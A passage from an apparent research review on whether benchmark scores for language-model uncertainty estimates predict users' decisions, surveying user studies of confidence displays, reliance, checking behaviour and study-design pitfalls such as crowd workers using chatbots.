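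Someone who asks about a drug dosage needs to know whether the answer is wrong, and how much other people disagree about it is an unreliable guide. *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2025) points out that people can be very sure and mostly wrong, or unsure and mostly right. A model whose uncertainty perfectly matched people's would be confident about popular misconceptions and express doubt mainly where its users already had some, but a warning is most useful when the user would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that similar uncertainty might make a model's behaviour easier to interpret, while dissimilar uncertainty might let people and models compensate for each other's weaknesses. Testing either possibility would require giving users the estimates and measuring their decisions.

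### Benchmark scores and users' decisions

No published study appears to have correlated the ECE, Brier or AUROC scores of several uncertainty methods with the decisions of people who used the estimates. Devic and colleagues complained that nobody had shown this link, so their complaint still seems correct.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes closest to comparing automated scores with users' results, since it reports both a score for a model's uncertainty and a test with people. In its puzzle task, a person tells an AI which piece to place but cannot see which one it picks. People accepted 78% of wrong placements when they saw only the AI's usual messages, and 36% when the messages described the piece and expressed doubt about placements that the researchers knew to be wrong. When the doubt was instead based on the model's own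 uncertainty, which had an AUROC of about 0.55, it did not improve decisions. This fits the idea that AUROC matters to users, but it compares perfect warnings with nearly random ones. Developers usually have to choose between methods with much closer AUROCs, such as 0.75 and 0.80.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments showing that better calibration does not guarantee better decisions. One is Vodrahalli and colleagues' test of exaggerated advice. In the other, confidence scores helped people whether or not the scores were calibrated. Neither experiment shows how well automated scores would rank a larger set of methods.

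Testing directly whether AUROC predicts users' decision accuracy would be expensive because each method supplies only one data point. Suppose researchers test seven methods, each with a separate group of 100 people, and find a correlation of 0.7. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.95, so the result would be compatible with no correlation. With 20 methods and 2,000 people, the interval would still run from 0.37 to 0.87.

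Researchers would also have to record more than one score. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) reports an average correlation of only −0.15 between ECE and AUROC across models. A low ECE is good, so the correlation would be negative if the scores agreed, but this one is weak. Two completely uncorrelated scores cannot both correlate above 0.71 with users' decisions, because the squares of those two correlations cannot add up to more than 1. So at least one of these popular scores is probably a mediocre guide to users' decisions.

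Developers already have to choose between scores without this evidence. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one formula for rescaling a model's stated confidence had the better ECE (0.048 compared with 0.077), while another had the better Brier score (0.174 compared with 0.179). The researchers used the second formula for tasks in which AI assists people, because the Brier score also reflects how well low-confidence answers stand out. The mathematics of proper scores supports that choice, but a difference of 0.005 may be too small to affect anyone's decisions.

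### Benchmark accuracy and the accuracy of users

There is much better evidence on the related question of whether a model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how accurate people are when they use it. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 online workers each answered three questions alone and nine with GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They earned a small bonus for each right answer and could ask the chatbot whatever they liked. Half were assigned to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, and the others could use it straight away.

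The researchers also asked each model each question directly 50 times. When the model had to reply with a single letter, as in many benchmarks, its accuracy differed from its users' by an average of 21 percentage points across subjects and models. When it could answer freely, a more natural test that still involved no users, the difference fell by about half, to 10 points.

Results for individual questions were harder to predict.

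| Prediction for each question | Correlation, chatbot at once | Correlation, own attempt first |
|---|---|---|
| Users' accuracy, from the model's accuracy alone | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Users' improvement, from the model's accuracy alone | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Users' accuracy, from the model's and people's separate accuracies | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Chang and colleagues calculated that sampling noise alone would have lowered the correlation in the first row to between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise does not explain most of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. A similar estimate of the ceiling would have helped to interpret Wu and colleagues' 0.8.

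GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when the models worked alone, but its users were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than Llama's. Chang and colleagues overstate this result when they say that the models' own accuracy "fails to predict" that of users. The model with the higher benchmark score also had the more accurate users, and the correlation of 0.45 is well above zero. But anyone relying on the benchmark would have greatly overestimated how much the choice of model would matter to these users.

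*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history, drawn from ten scenarios written with doctors. Participants had to choose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be involved. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could consult any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

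| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Mentioned one to users | Chose the right response when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In every chatbot group, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right response about as often.

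The models lost accuracy partly because people left out details. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave incomplete information, and only seven of those users added more symptoms later. Participants also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. The participants' final lists were only slightly better, with 39% of conditions relevant.

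Bean and colleagues then tested the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. Scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with users' results, and some scores above 80% corresponded to user results below 20%. The size of the gap is convincing, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence because there were only ten scenarios and some had few exam questions. Tinnitus had six, so one question changed the score by 17 points. Replacing the participants with simulated patients did not help much in predicting users' results. The simulated patients named relevant conditions 61% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people on this task.

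The models date from 2024, and current ones would do better when tested without users. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether users would also do better or the gap between the models' results and users' results would widen. The result also depends on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model gave the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which details to enter and which suggestions to reject.

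### What carries over to uncertainty estimates

Missing details are likely to affect uncertainty estimates as much as answers. Chang and colleagues examined over 300 conversations in which users answered a question wrongly, although GPT-4o alone had answered it correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, and its failures in the rest were often due to users asking a different or incomplete question. A benchmark measures confidence in answers to the complete question. If a user omits a symptom, the model may be confident in a good answer to the wrong question, and Goloburda and colleagues' results suggest that its uncertainty may not rise to reflect the omission.

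Differences between uncertainty methods may also shrink when people use them, as the difference between GPT-4o and Llama did. People ignore some advice and correct some mistakes, so a better estimate will change only some of their decisions. Nobody has measured this for uncertainty estimates, but it is a reason to doubt that users would notice a lead of 0.02 in AUROC.

Uncertainty methods could help people choose among a chatbot's suggestions, which participants had trouble doing. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, twice as often as participants named one. A confidence figure beside each condition could close part of that gap if it were higher for relevant conditions than for irrelevant ones. AUROC measures this ability to tell good answers from bad, at least for the answers in the benchmark, but accuracy does not. The weak link between benchmark accuracy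 and users' results therefore does not show that AUROC would predict those results equally badly.

Both studies also asked people to put a problem into their own words, which many uses of uncertainty estimates do not require. For example, when a teacher checks a model's marks, the software writes the prompt, and the teacher sees the same student answer as the model. Since much of the gap in both studies came from what users typed, benchmark scores may predict decisions better when users do not write the prompt.

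## Experiments in which users see uncertainty

In most experiments on displayed uncertainty, researchers show participants a prepared answer, so participants do not have to write a prompt. The answer appears with or without a sign of how reliable it is, and researchers record whether participants believe it, rely on it, check it or reach the right decision.

Showing users a model's uncertainty can fail to help them for several unrelated reasons. The estimate may be poor, so that wrong answers appear as reliable as right ones. Users may misread or ignore a good estimate because of how the software displays it. They may already know which answers to doubt, or have no better option than to accept a doubtful one. Most of the experiments vary the display without measuring the quality of the estimate, so when they find no benefit, they don't show whether the uncertainty method was at fault.

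Before chatbots were common, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy ran an experiment that showed people an AI's confidence scores (*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, 2020). According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), the scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones that had similar confidence scores.

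### What people believe about an answer

Most chatbots do not display their internal confidence, so readers infer it from the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 people in the United States could do this. In the first experiment, 122 of them read questions with a model's answers and its usual explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Participants did not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

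Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did. The choice of questions may explain part of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions across levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to a chatbot that is right more often would overestimate its accuracy on these questions even if they judge it well in ordinary use.

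In the second experiment, another 179 people read explanations of three lengths that began with wording of low, medium or high confidence. People were more confident when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not come with more accurate answers.

When the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. However, the researchers selected these matching cases from the second experiment after it was run. No group used a model whose wording was reliable throughout, and such a group might have learned to pay more attention to the wording.

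Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found small effects in a much larger experiment that they ran in June 2025. Each of 5,151 US adults who regularly used AI saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the wrong dose started at five times the right one. Some participants saw no indicator. Others saw one of these:

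- a label for high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent speech bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a confident or doubtful sentence

The researchers assigned the confidence levels themselves, so the levels did not reflect any model's uncertainty. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. They rated right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. The assigned confidence level affected their ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

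The types of indicator produced similar results, which often did not differ from those with no indicator. But this comparison averages over high and low confidence. A label that worked as intended, raising belief when it showed high confidence and lowering it when it showed low confidence, could appear to have no effect on average.

After giving their ratings, participants learned whether the answer was right. The differences in trust between types of indicator then disappeared, while trust in right and wrong answers differed by 1.9 standard deviations. Trust also fell further after high confidence than after low confidence, at least partly because it had started higher. Indicators can still be useful, because people need them earlier, when they are deciding what to do and don't yet know whether the answer is right.

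### Percentages and words

Warren and colleagues had first interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 about possible displays of uncertainty. Most preferred percentages because they seemed exact, but disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from a source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

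These readings lead to different behaviour. A user who takes "85%" as the chance that an answer is right expects about one answer in seven to be wrong. One who takes it as the share of the text that is accurate will look for errors in every answer, and one who thinks the software has already checked the answer may not look at all. A benchmark would give the estimate the same score in all three cases.

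In the large experiment, percentages got the lowest initial trust ratings, 0.13 standard deviations below high and low labels, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Many of the answers were wrong, so lower trust is not necessarily worse. The interviews and trust ratings cannot show which display would lead to better decisions.

In a survey of 1,000 US adults by the same researchers, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, compared with 59% for everyday information. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often looked for other information online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

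The same phrase expressing uncertainty can seem stronger or weaker depending on who uses it and what else they say. Experiments on this have mostly measured how much users rely on the model.

### Whether people rely on the answer

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested people's reliance on AI with a game about the capitals of little-known countries. Each of 25 participants saw 106 questions, each with the start of an AI's reply but not its answer. These openings were phrases that language models often produce, such as "I'm certain it's". For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer later.

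Participants relied on the AI about 90% of the time when the phrase was confident and about 10% of the time when it was doubtful. They also relied on it about 90% of the time after plain statements such as "The answer is", so they treated the absence of doubt as confidence. This is risky if models rarely volunteer doubt, and in tests of nine models from 2023, the same researchers found that they seldom did so unless prompted. When the models used confident wording on four-option questions, they were right only 53% of the time, so people who rely on most such answers will accept many errors.

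A follow-up, *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the meaning of a phrase depends on the other phrases an AI uses. Fifty people played with two scripted agents that answered the same 30 geography questions. Both agents used moderately confident phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's", but one mixed them with very confident phrases and the other with doubtful ones. Participants relied on the moderate phrases 52% of the time when the agent was usually confident and 57% when it was usually doubtful.

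Two further experiments, each with 50 new participants, tested other features of the conversation. People relied on moderate phrases more in college mathematics (59%) than in law (50%), and an opening such as "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Reliance also differed by about 30% between people who saw an agent as more competent and those who saw it as less competent, but this is a correlation, since the experiment did not vary competence directly.

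Zhou and colleagues conclude that calibrated wording is not enough to predict how people will behave. Their results support this, but the choice of phrase mattered much more than its context. Reliance was 95% for very confident phrases and 10% for doubtful ones, but it differed by only five points when different agents used the same phrase. The statistical evidence for this five-point difference is also weaker than it looks. The reported test appears to count 1,000 random resamples of each agent's data as separate observations, and drawing more resamples can make such a test as significant as a researcher wants.

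The grammatical form of a hedge can also affect how much people rely on an answer. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with medical questions. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Both phrases express doubt without specifying how much, so the difference comes from the wording rather than the estimate. A benchmark that converted both phrases to the same probability would not detect this difference.

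Villavicencio and colleagues ran their own experiment to find out whether more detailed estimates help. They recruited 192 US adults, most with a university degree and none with a medical job, and gave each of them eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. GPT-4o mini had answered four correctly and four wrongly. All participants saw the same answers and could follow links or search the web before deciding. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of 48:

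- The control group saw no uncertainty.
- The answer-level group saw a bar showing the uncertainty that the model had stated for the whole answer.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram of the main claim, with arguments for and against it and a figure for the uncertainty of each.
- The token-level group saw words shaded in red, with darker shades for words with lower token probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final answer right |
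|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Answer level | 66% | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Relation level | 67% | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Token level | 73% | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Only the token-level increase in agreement was statistically significant. People in that group accepted about six percentage points more of both right and wrong answers, so the shading made them more willing to agree but no better at judging when to agree. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marks on single words reassure people about the rest of the answer. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others found them distracting.

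The other displays barely changed how often people agreed with the AI, but they made people less sure of their final answers. On a five-point scale, confidence averaged 4.25 in the control group, 4.09 with the answer-level display and 3.96 with the relation-level display. Lower confidence was appropriate because people got about a third of the questions wrong.

### Whether people check it

Participants in the relation-level group checked less than the control group did. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56%, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues see a risk that people will rely on a detailed display instead of checking the facts elsewhere.

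Interpreted more favourably, their data suggest that the relation-level display may have saved people some unnecessary searches. The group that saw it searched on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong, the same as the control group's overall rate, but on only 16% of those it got right. The control group's rate did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. However, the relation-level display did not make people faster or more accurate, so the benefit was limited at best.

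The uncertainty figures may also not have caused the change, because the diagram added arguments for and against the answer, and users can judge a counterargument without a number beside it. A group that saw the same diagram without the numbers would have shown how much the numbers contributed.

A chatbot can also deal with uncertainty by asking the user for missing details, as Kirchhof and colleagues recommend. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how such questions affect users. They gave 180 people tasks such as choosing a flat or planning a trip, and half of them first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a budget limit. People who had answered the questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them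 unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the task that the assistant had asked about.

The assistant in that experiment displayed no confidence estimate, but the result is relevant to evaluating ways to resolve ambiguity. A clarifying question can remove uncertainty about what the user wants without correcting other errors. A benchmark that measured only how much the answer improved would not record that users checked it less.

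### Whether decisions improve

None of the three displays of medical uncertainty significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. But with 48 people per group answering eight questions each, the 95% confidence interval for a difference between two groups is roughly plus or minus seven percentage points. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of three or four points, which would matter to patients.

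The estimates may also have been too poor to help. Villavicencio and colleagues chose common methods and did not study how well they detect errors. They made sure that the three displays did not obviously contradict one another, but all three could still have been wrong. Some participants noticed that the AI's certainty did not always match the quality of its answers.

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) reports a more encouraging result with code. Thirty programmers completed tasks with code suggested by an AI, and the study compared unmarked suggestions with two kinds of highlighting. One highlighted the tokens the model had given the lowest probabilities. The other highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would be most likely to edit. Highlighting the likely edits helped programmers work faster and make more targeted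 changes.

Low probability is an imperfect sign of a mistake in code. If a programmer could reasonably call a variable "total", "sum" or "result", each name may have a fairly low probability even though all three work. Goloburda and colleagues found the same problem with questions that have several right answers. Highlighting based on predicted edits can skip these harmless choices and mark the code that the programmer needs to change. The programmers also asked for control over how much the software highlighted, and for explanations of the highlighting to help them find the underlying bug.

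This benefit in speed and effort appeared in a small group doing one kind of work, so it may not hold for medical or legal questions. People who read medical advice usually cannot test it in a few seconds, the way a programmer can test a line of code.

Palod and colleagues tested whether seeing reasons to doubt an answer can help people who have no way to check it. They gave high-school graduates difficult problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry along with DeepSeek R1's answers, half of which were wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgement of whether an answer was right. There were five groups of 25 people. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and about 53% of wrong ones. Those who also saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 68% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones.

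People who saw both sides judged correctly 60% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. Palod and colleagues conclude that showing both sides was the only approach that truly improved people's ability to tell right from wrong. But people who saw the model's full reasoning trace, the text it generated before answering, were also right 60% of the time. They accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. With about 200 judgements per group, a difference of six or seven points could be due to chance.

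These arguments are explanations rather than uncertainty estimates, but users can compare a specific objection with what they know, which they can't do with a percentage. The relation-level diagram also contained objections but did not improve accuracy. Its users could follow links and search the web, so they may have needed the arguments less.

### Why the results differ

The displayed phrase changed reliance by about 80 percentage points in the capitals game, while the confidence level in Warren and colleagues' experiment changed belief by only 0.15 on a five-point scale. The two outcomes are not directly comparable, and participants also had very different information. In the game, the answer was hidden and the question was obscure, so participants had almost nothing to go on except the phrase. In the other experiment, people read a complete and plausible answer, and the confidence level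 was a small addition to it. Ordinary chatbot users are closer to the second group. The capitals game can show how people interpret phrases, but it probably exaggerates how much a hedge changes their behaviour in normal use.

People in these experiments responded to signs of confidence whether or not the signs were accurate. Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the answer the same, Warren and colleagues assigned confidence arbitrarily, and Zhou and colleagues scripted their agents. In each case, stronger signs of confidence made people more willing to believe or rely on the answer. Displaying a poor estimate can therefore do harm, because people cannot easily tell that it is poor.

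It is less clear how good an estimate needs to be. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, perfect warnings helped people a great deal, but nearly random ones did not help. Available methods usually fall between these extremes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions.

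Even in that range, many errors look like right answers. In the same review's example, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to withhold over half of its right answers to bring its error rate down to 5%. If it instead showed those right answers with warnings, users would have a lot of checking to do and might start to ignore the warnings.

What users know also limits how much an estimate can help, even when it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and gives 90% confidence on half of them and 60% on the rest. Someone who would be right 55% of the time alone and cannot check the AI's answers should follow it on every question, and will be right 75% of the time with or without the confidence figures. Someone who would be right 70% of the time on the questions where the AI is 60% confident should ignore the AI on those, and can reach 80% overall. The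 figures help the second person only if he did not already know which questions were hard for the AI.

This would explain why better-calibrated trust did not lead to better decisions in the study by Zhang and colleagues. A warning is useful only if people have a better option, such as their own knowledge, a reliable source or the choice to do nothing. Access to a search engine is not always enough, as one participant in the medical experiment reported checking carefully and being very confident but got only half of the answers right.

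People may also start out relying on the AI too much or too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right only 50% of the time after seeing its answer, so they would have done much better by always following it. When the AI contradicted them, each extra point of confidence in their initial answer lowered the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by about 42%. Explanations did not improve their accuracy.

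When people rely too little on an AI, a display that makes them agree with it more often can improve their decisions, even if it doesn't help them tell good answers from bad. Vodrahalli and colleagues' exaggerated advice probably worked this way. In the medical experiment, the AI was right only half the time and people still accepted more than half of its wrong answers, so raising agreement brought no gain. The same display could therefore help in one experiment and fail in another, even if the uncertainty estimates were equally good in both.

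Attitudes may also have changed. In the medical experiment, many participants in the control group checked answers because they had learned from earlier errors to be careful. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that uncertainty displays may help such people less. The participants' education and the prominent search box may also have made checking more common than it would be at home.

### Which experiments can rank uncertainty methods

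To rank uncertainty methods, an experiment has to show people the same answers in the same display and change only the estimates, which few of these experiments do.

| Experiment | Participants | Source of the uncertainty | What the researchers varied | Can rank methods? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | 301 | Wording set by prompts, compared with token probabilities | Wording and length | No |
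| Zhou and colleagues, hidden capitals | 25 | Phrases that models often use | Phrase | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, REL-A.I. | 50 per experiment | Scripted phrases | Other phrases, greeting, subject | No |
| Warren and colleagues | 5,151 | Levels assigned by the researchers | Confidence level and display | No |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | 192 | Stated uncertainty or token probabilities | Method, level of detail and display together | No |
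| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 30 | Token probabilities or predicted edits | Method, with highlighting for both | Yes, for two methods |

The medical experiment comes close, because it used different methods for different groups. But the token-level and answer-level groups differed in the source of the estimate, its level of detail and how the screen looked. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level of detail needs its own methods and displays, and that forcing them into one format would be unrealistic. Their approach is reasonable for comparing finished designs, but it does not show whether token probabilities are better or worse than stated uncertainty, since a different display of the same numbers might have reversed the result.

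Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided most of this problem by highlighting tokens in both cases, so their experiment can rank two sources of uncertainty by their value to programmers. To learn whether a benchmark would have predicted that ranking, researchers would also need to score both signals on how well they find errors in the same code. Those scores might even rank the signals differently, because one signal is meant to predict what people will change and the other reflects which tokens the model assigned low probability.

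## Weaknesses of user studies and cheaper ways to involve people

User studies measure what people do, but they also have weaknesses. A study can set the wrong task, recruit people who don't do the task themselves, or involve too few people to tell similar methods apart. Researchers have documented cases of each.

### Easier tasks and ratings of trust

Real decisions take time to study, so researchers often use quicker substitutes, such as asking participants to predict what an AI will do (a proxy task) or to rate how much they trust it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested both substitutes with pictures of meals. In the proxy task, 183 online workers saw the true fat content of each meal and predicted whether the AI would call it fatty. In the real task, workers judged for themselves whether each meal was fatty, and 65 of them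 had the AI's advice with explanations. Each explanation either showed four similar meals or listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the proxy task (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Trust in the real task (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Right answers when the AI was right, real task | 78% | 81% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong, real task | 63% | 48% |

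In the real task, people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients but caught fewer of its errors. The AI was right about three-quarters of the meals, so overall accuracy was nearly the same for both kinds of explanation (about 74% and 73%). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The evidence is stronger against ratings than against proxy tasks. In the proxy task, people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both kinds of explanation, so the result did not show that one kind was better for catching errors. The trust ratings in the real task were more misleading because they favoured the worse explanation.

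Buçinca and colleagues suggest that a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skip it. Asking people to think aloud may have a similar effect. Eight of the 11 people who thought aloud during the real task preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. But most of the 11 were graduate students, who may differ from online workers in other ways.

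The same doubts apply to the experiments that recorded only people's belief in an answer, and to the capitals game, which hid the answers.

### Participants who look answers up or ask a chatbot

Participants in online studies can search the web or ask a chatbot for answers. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) first tried real trivia questions in a game where participants bet on an AI's answers. Participants looked up the answers to win more money, so the researchers switched to invented questions that nobody could look up. This stopped the cheating but also prevented participants from using their own knowledge, which strongly affects how much a confidence figure can help.

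Estimates of chatbot use vary widely. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) asked 168 workers on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, to summarise scientific abstracts in July 2023. Its software classified about a third of the summaries as written by a chatbot. Chatbots have a large advantage at summarising, so this figure may not apply to other studies.

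Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk as likely chatbot users, based on copying, pasting and participants' own reports. They flagged nobody in another group of 50 on Prolific who had been asked not to use AI, although a drop from four people to none could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk cut estimated chatbot use to about 28%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Xu and Malkin could not verify who had really used a chatbot.

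*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often online workers use AI to complete studies. Sehgal and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their study submissions. ChatGPT had helped with only 1% of the submissions, and 5% of the workers made 64% of these. About half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or exact answers. Experiments on decisions often collect such responses, and Prolific's AI detector does not screen them. The workers were paid in all 60 cases where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record. The 1% may be too low, because most of the workers also used other AI services that Sehgal and colleagues could not observe.

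A small amount of outside help does little harm to a comparison of displays. Suppose a display raises accuracy by three percentage points, but 10% of participants ignore it and copy another chatbot's answers. The measured gain falls to 2.7 points, and the study needs about 23% more people to detect it. If 80% of participants copy answers, the gain falls to 0.6 points and the study needs 25 times as many people. Choosing a platform where few participants cheat therefore matters far more than eliminating the cheating that remains there.

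Chatbot users also look things up in normal use. Villavicencio and colleagues allowed this in their medical experiment and recorded how often people did it. Allowing it is more realistic than banning it when a display is meant to show people what to check.

### Low stakes and simulated systems

Experiments with small rewards may show less checking than real use. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' game, participants could bet at most 10 cents on each answer. A participant who values their time at $12 an hour, or 20 cents a minute, would not spend a minute checking an answer. Looking up a trivia answer can still be worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds, but checking a drug dose takes longer, and a real patient has much more to lose than 10 cents. However, people who know that researchers are watching may be more careful than they would be at home.

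Many experiments simulate the AI so that researchers can control when it is wrong and how confident it looks. In the ordinary rounds of the betting game, the computer drew the confidence at random from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. These ranges give an AUROC of 0.96, far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of published methods. The figures were also not strictly calibrated, since every answer with confidence above 55% was right. Participants could learn to use these figures quickly, but people might learn much less from a real model's confidence.

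Simulation is useful for finding out how people react to a particular pattern of errors, but not for ranking uncertainty methods.

### Few questions and outdated models

A benchmark may contain thousands of questions, but user studies often have fewer than 30. Villavicencio and colleagues used eight medical questions, and each participant in Warren and colleagues' experiment saw one of three. Recruiting more people does not make up for having few questions. Suppose a display's benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A study with eight questions then estimates the average benefit for questions of that kind with a standard error of at least 3.5 points, however many people take part. The minimum is 2.2 points with 20 questions and 0.7 with 200. Researchers can reduce this error at little cost by drawing each participant's questions at random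 from a large pool.

Results also depend on the model and the display. Xu and Malkin note that all the major companies released new models after the two had collected their data but before they finished analyzing it. Bean and colleagues' medical study, published in 2026, used chatbots from 2024. Benchmarks become outdated just as quickly, but researchers can rerun one on a new model within hours, whereas they have to recruit participants again to update a user study.

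Some findings probably last longer than others. People tend to read a plain statement as a confident one, and this may not depend on which model wrote it. But how much a display affects accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong and how well the estimates identify its errors.

### How well an ideal user could have done

If a confidence display does not improve decisions, people may have used it badly, or it may have contained little useful information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to know how well an ideal user would have done with the same information.

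In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call participants' decisions flawed only if a rational person could have worked out the best choice from what the study provided. Participants therefore need to know how their choices earn points and have some basis to judge how likely each outcome is. Researchers should also compare decisions with the best choice given the information available at the time, not with what happened later. If the forecast gave a high chance of rain, taking an umbrella was sensible even if the day stayed dry. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only 10 of those gave participants enough information to work out the best choice in at least one condition.

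This standard is hard to meet with confidence displays. A participant who sees "85%" but doesn't know how serious an error would be cannot work out whether to accept the answer. The standard matters less when a study only tests which of two displays leads to more right answers. Participants may have different ideas of the goal, but random assignment spreads those differences across both groups.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how well people rely on AI. Participants first answer alone, then see the AI's answer and decide again. The baseline is the score from always following either the person or the AI, whichever does better overall. The benchmark is the score an ideal user would get by choosing between them as well as possible on each question.

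In an invented example, people and an AI answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They agree on 600, of which 540 are right. They disagree on the other 400, so exactly one of them is right on each. The AI reports high confidence on 200 of these and is right on 160, and it reports low confidence on the other 200 and is right on 80. People alone therefore get 70% of the questions right, and the AI alone gets 78%. An ideal user who knows only the AI's answer and confidence level follows the AI when its confidence is high and keeps her own answer when it is low, which gives 82%. Showing the AI's confidence can therefore add at most four percentage points to the 78% that anyone could get by always following the AI.

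Suppose two groups see this figure in different displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when they disagreed with it | 50% | 75% |
| Right answers | 76% | 78% |
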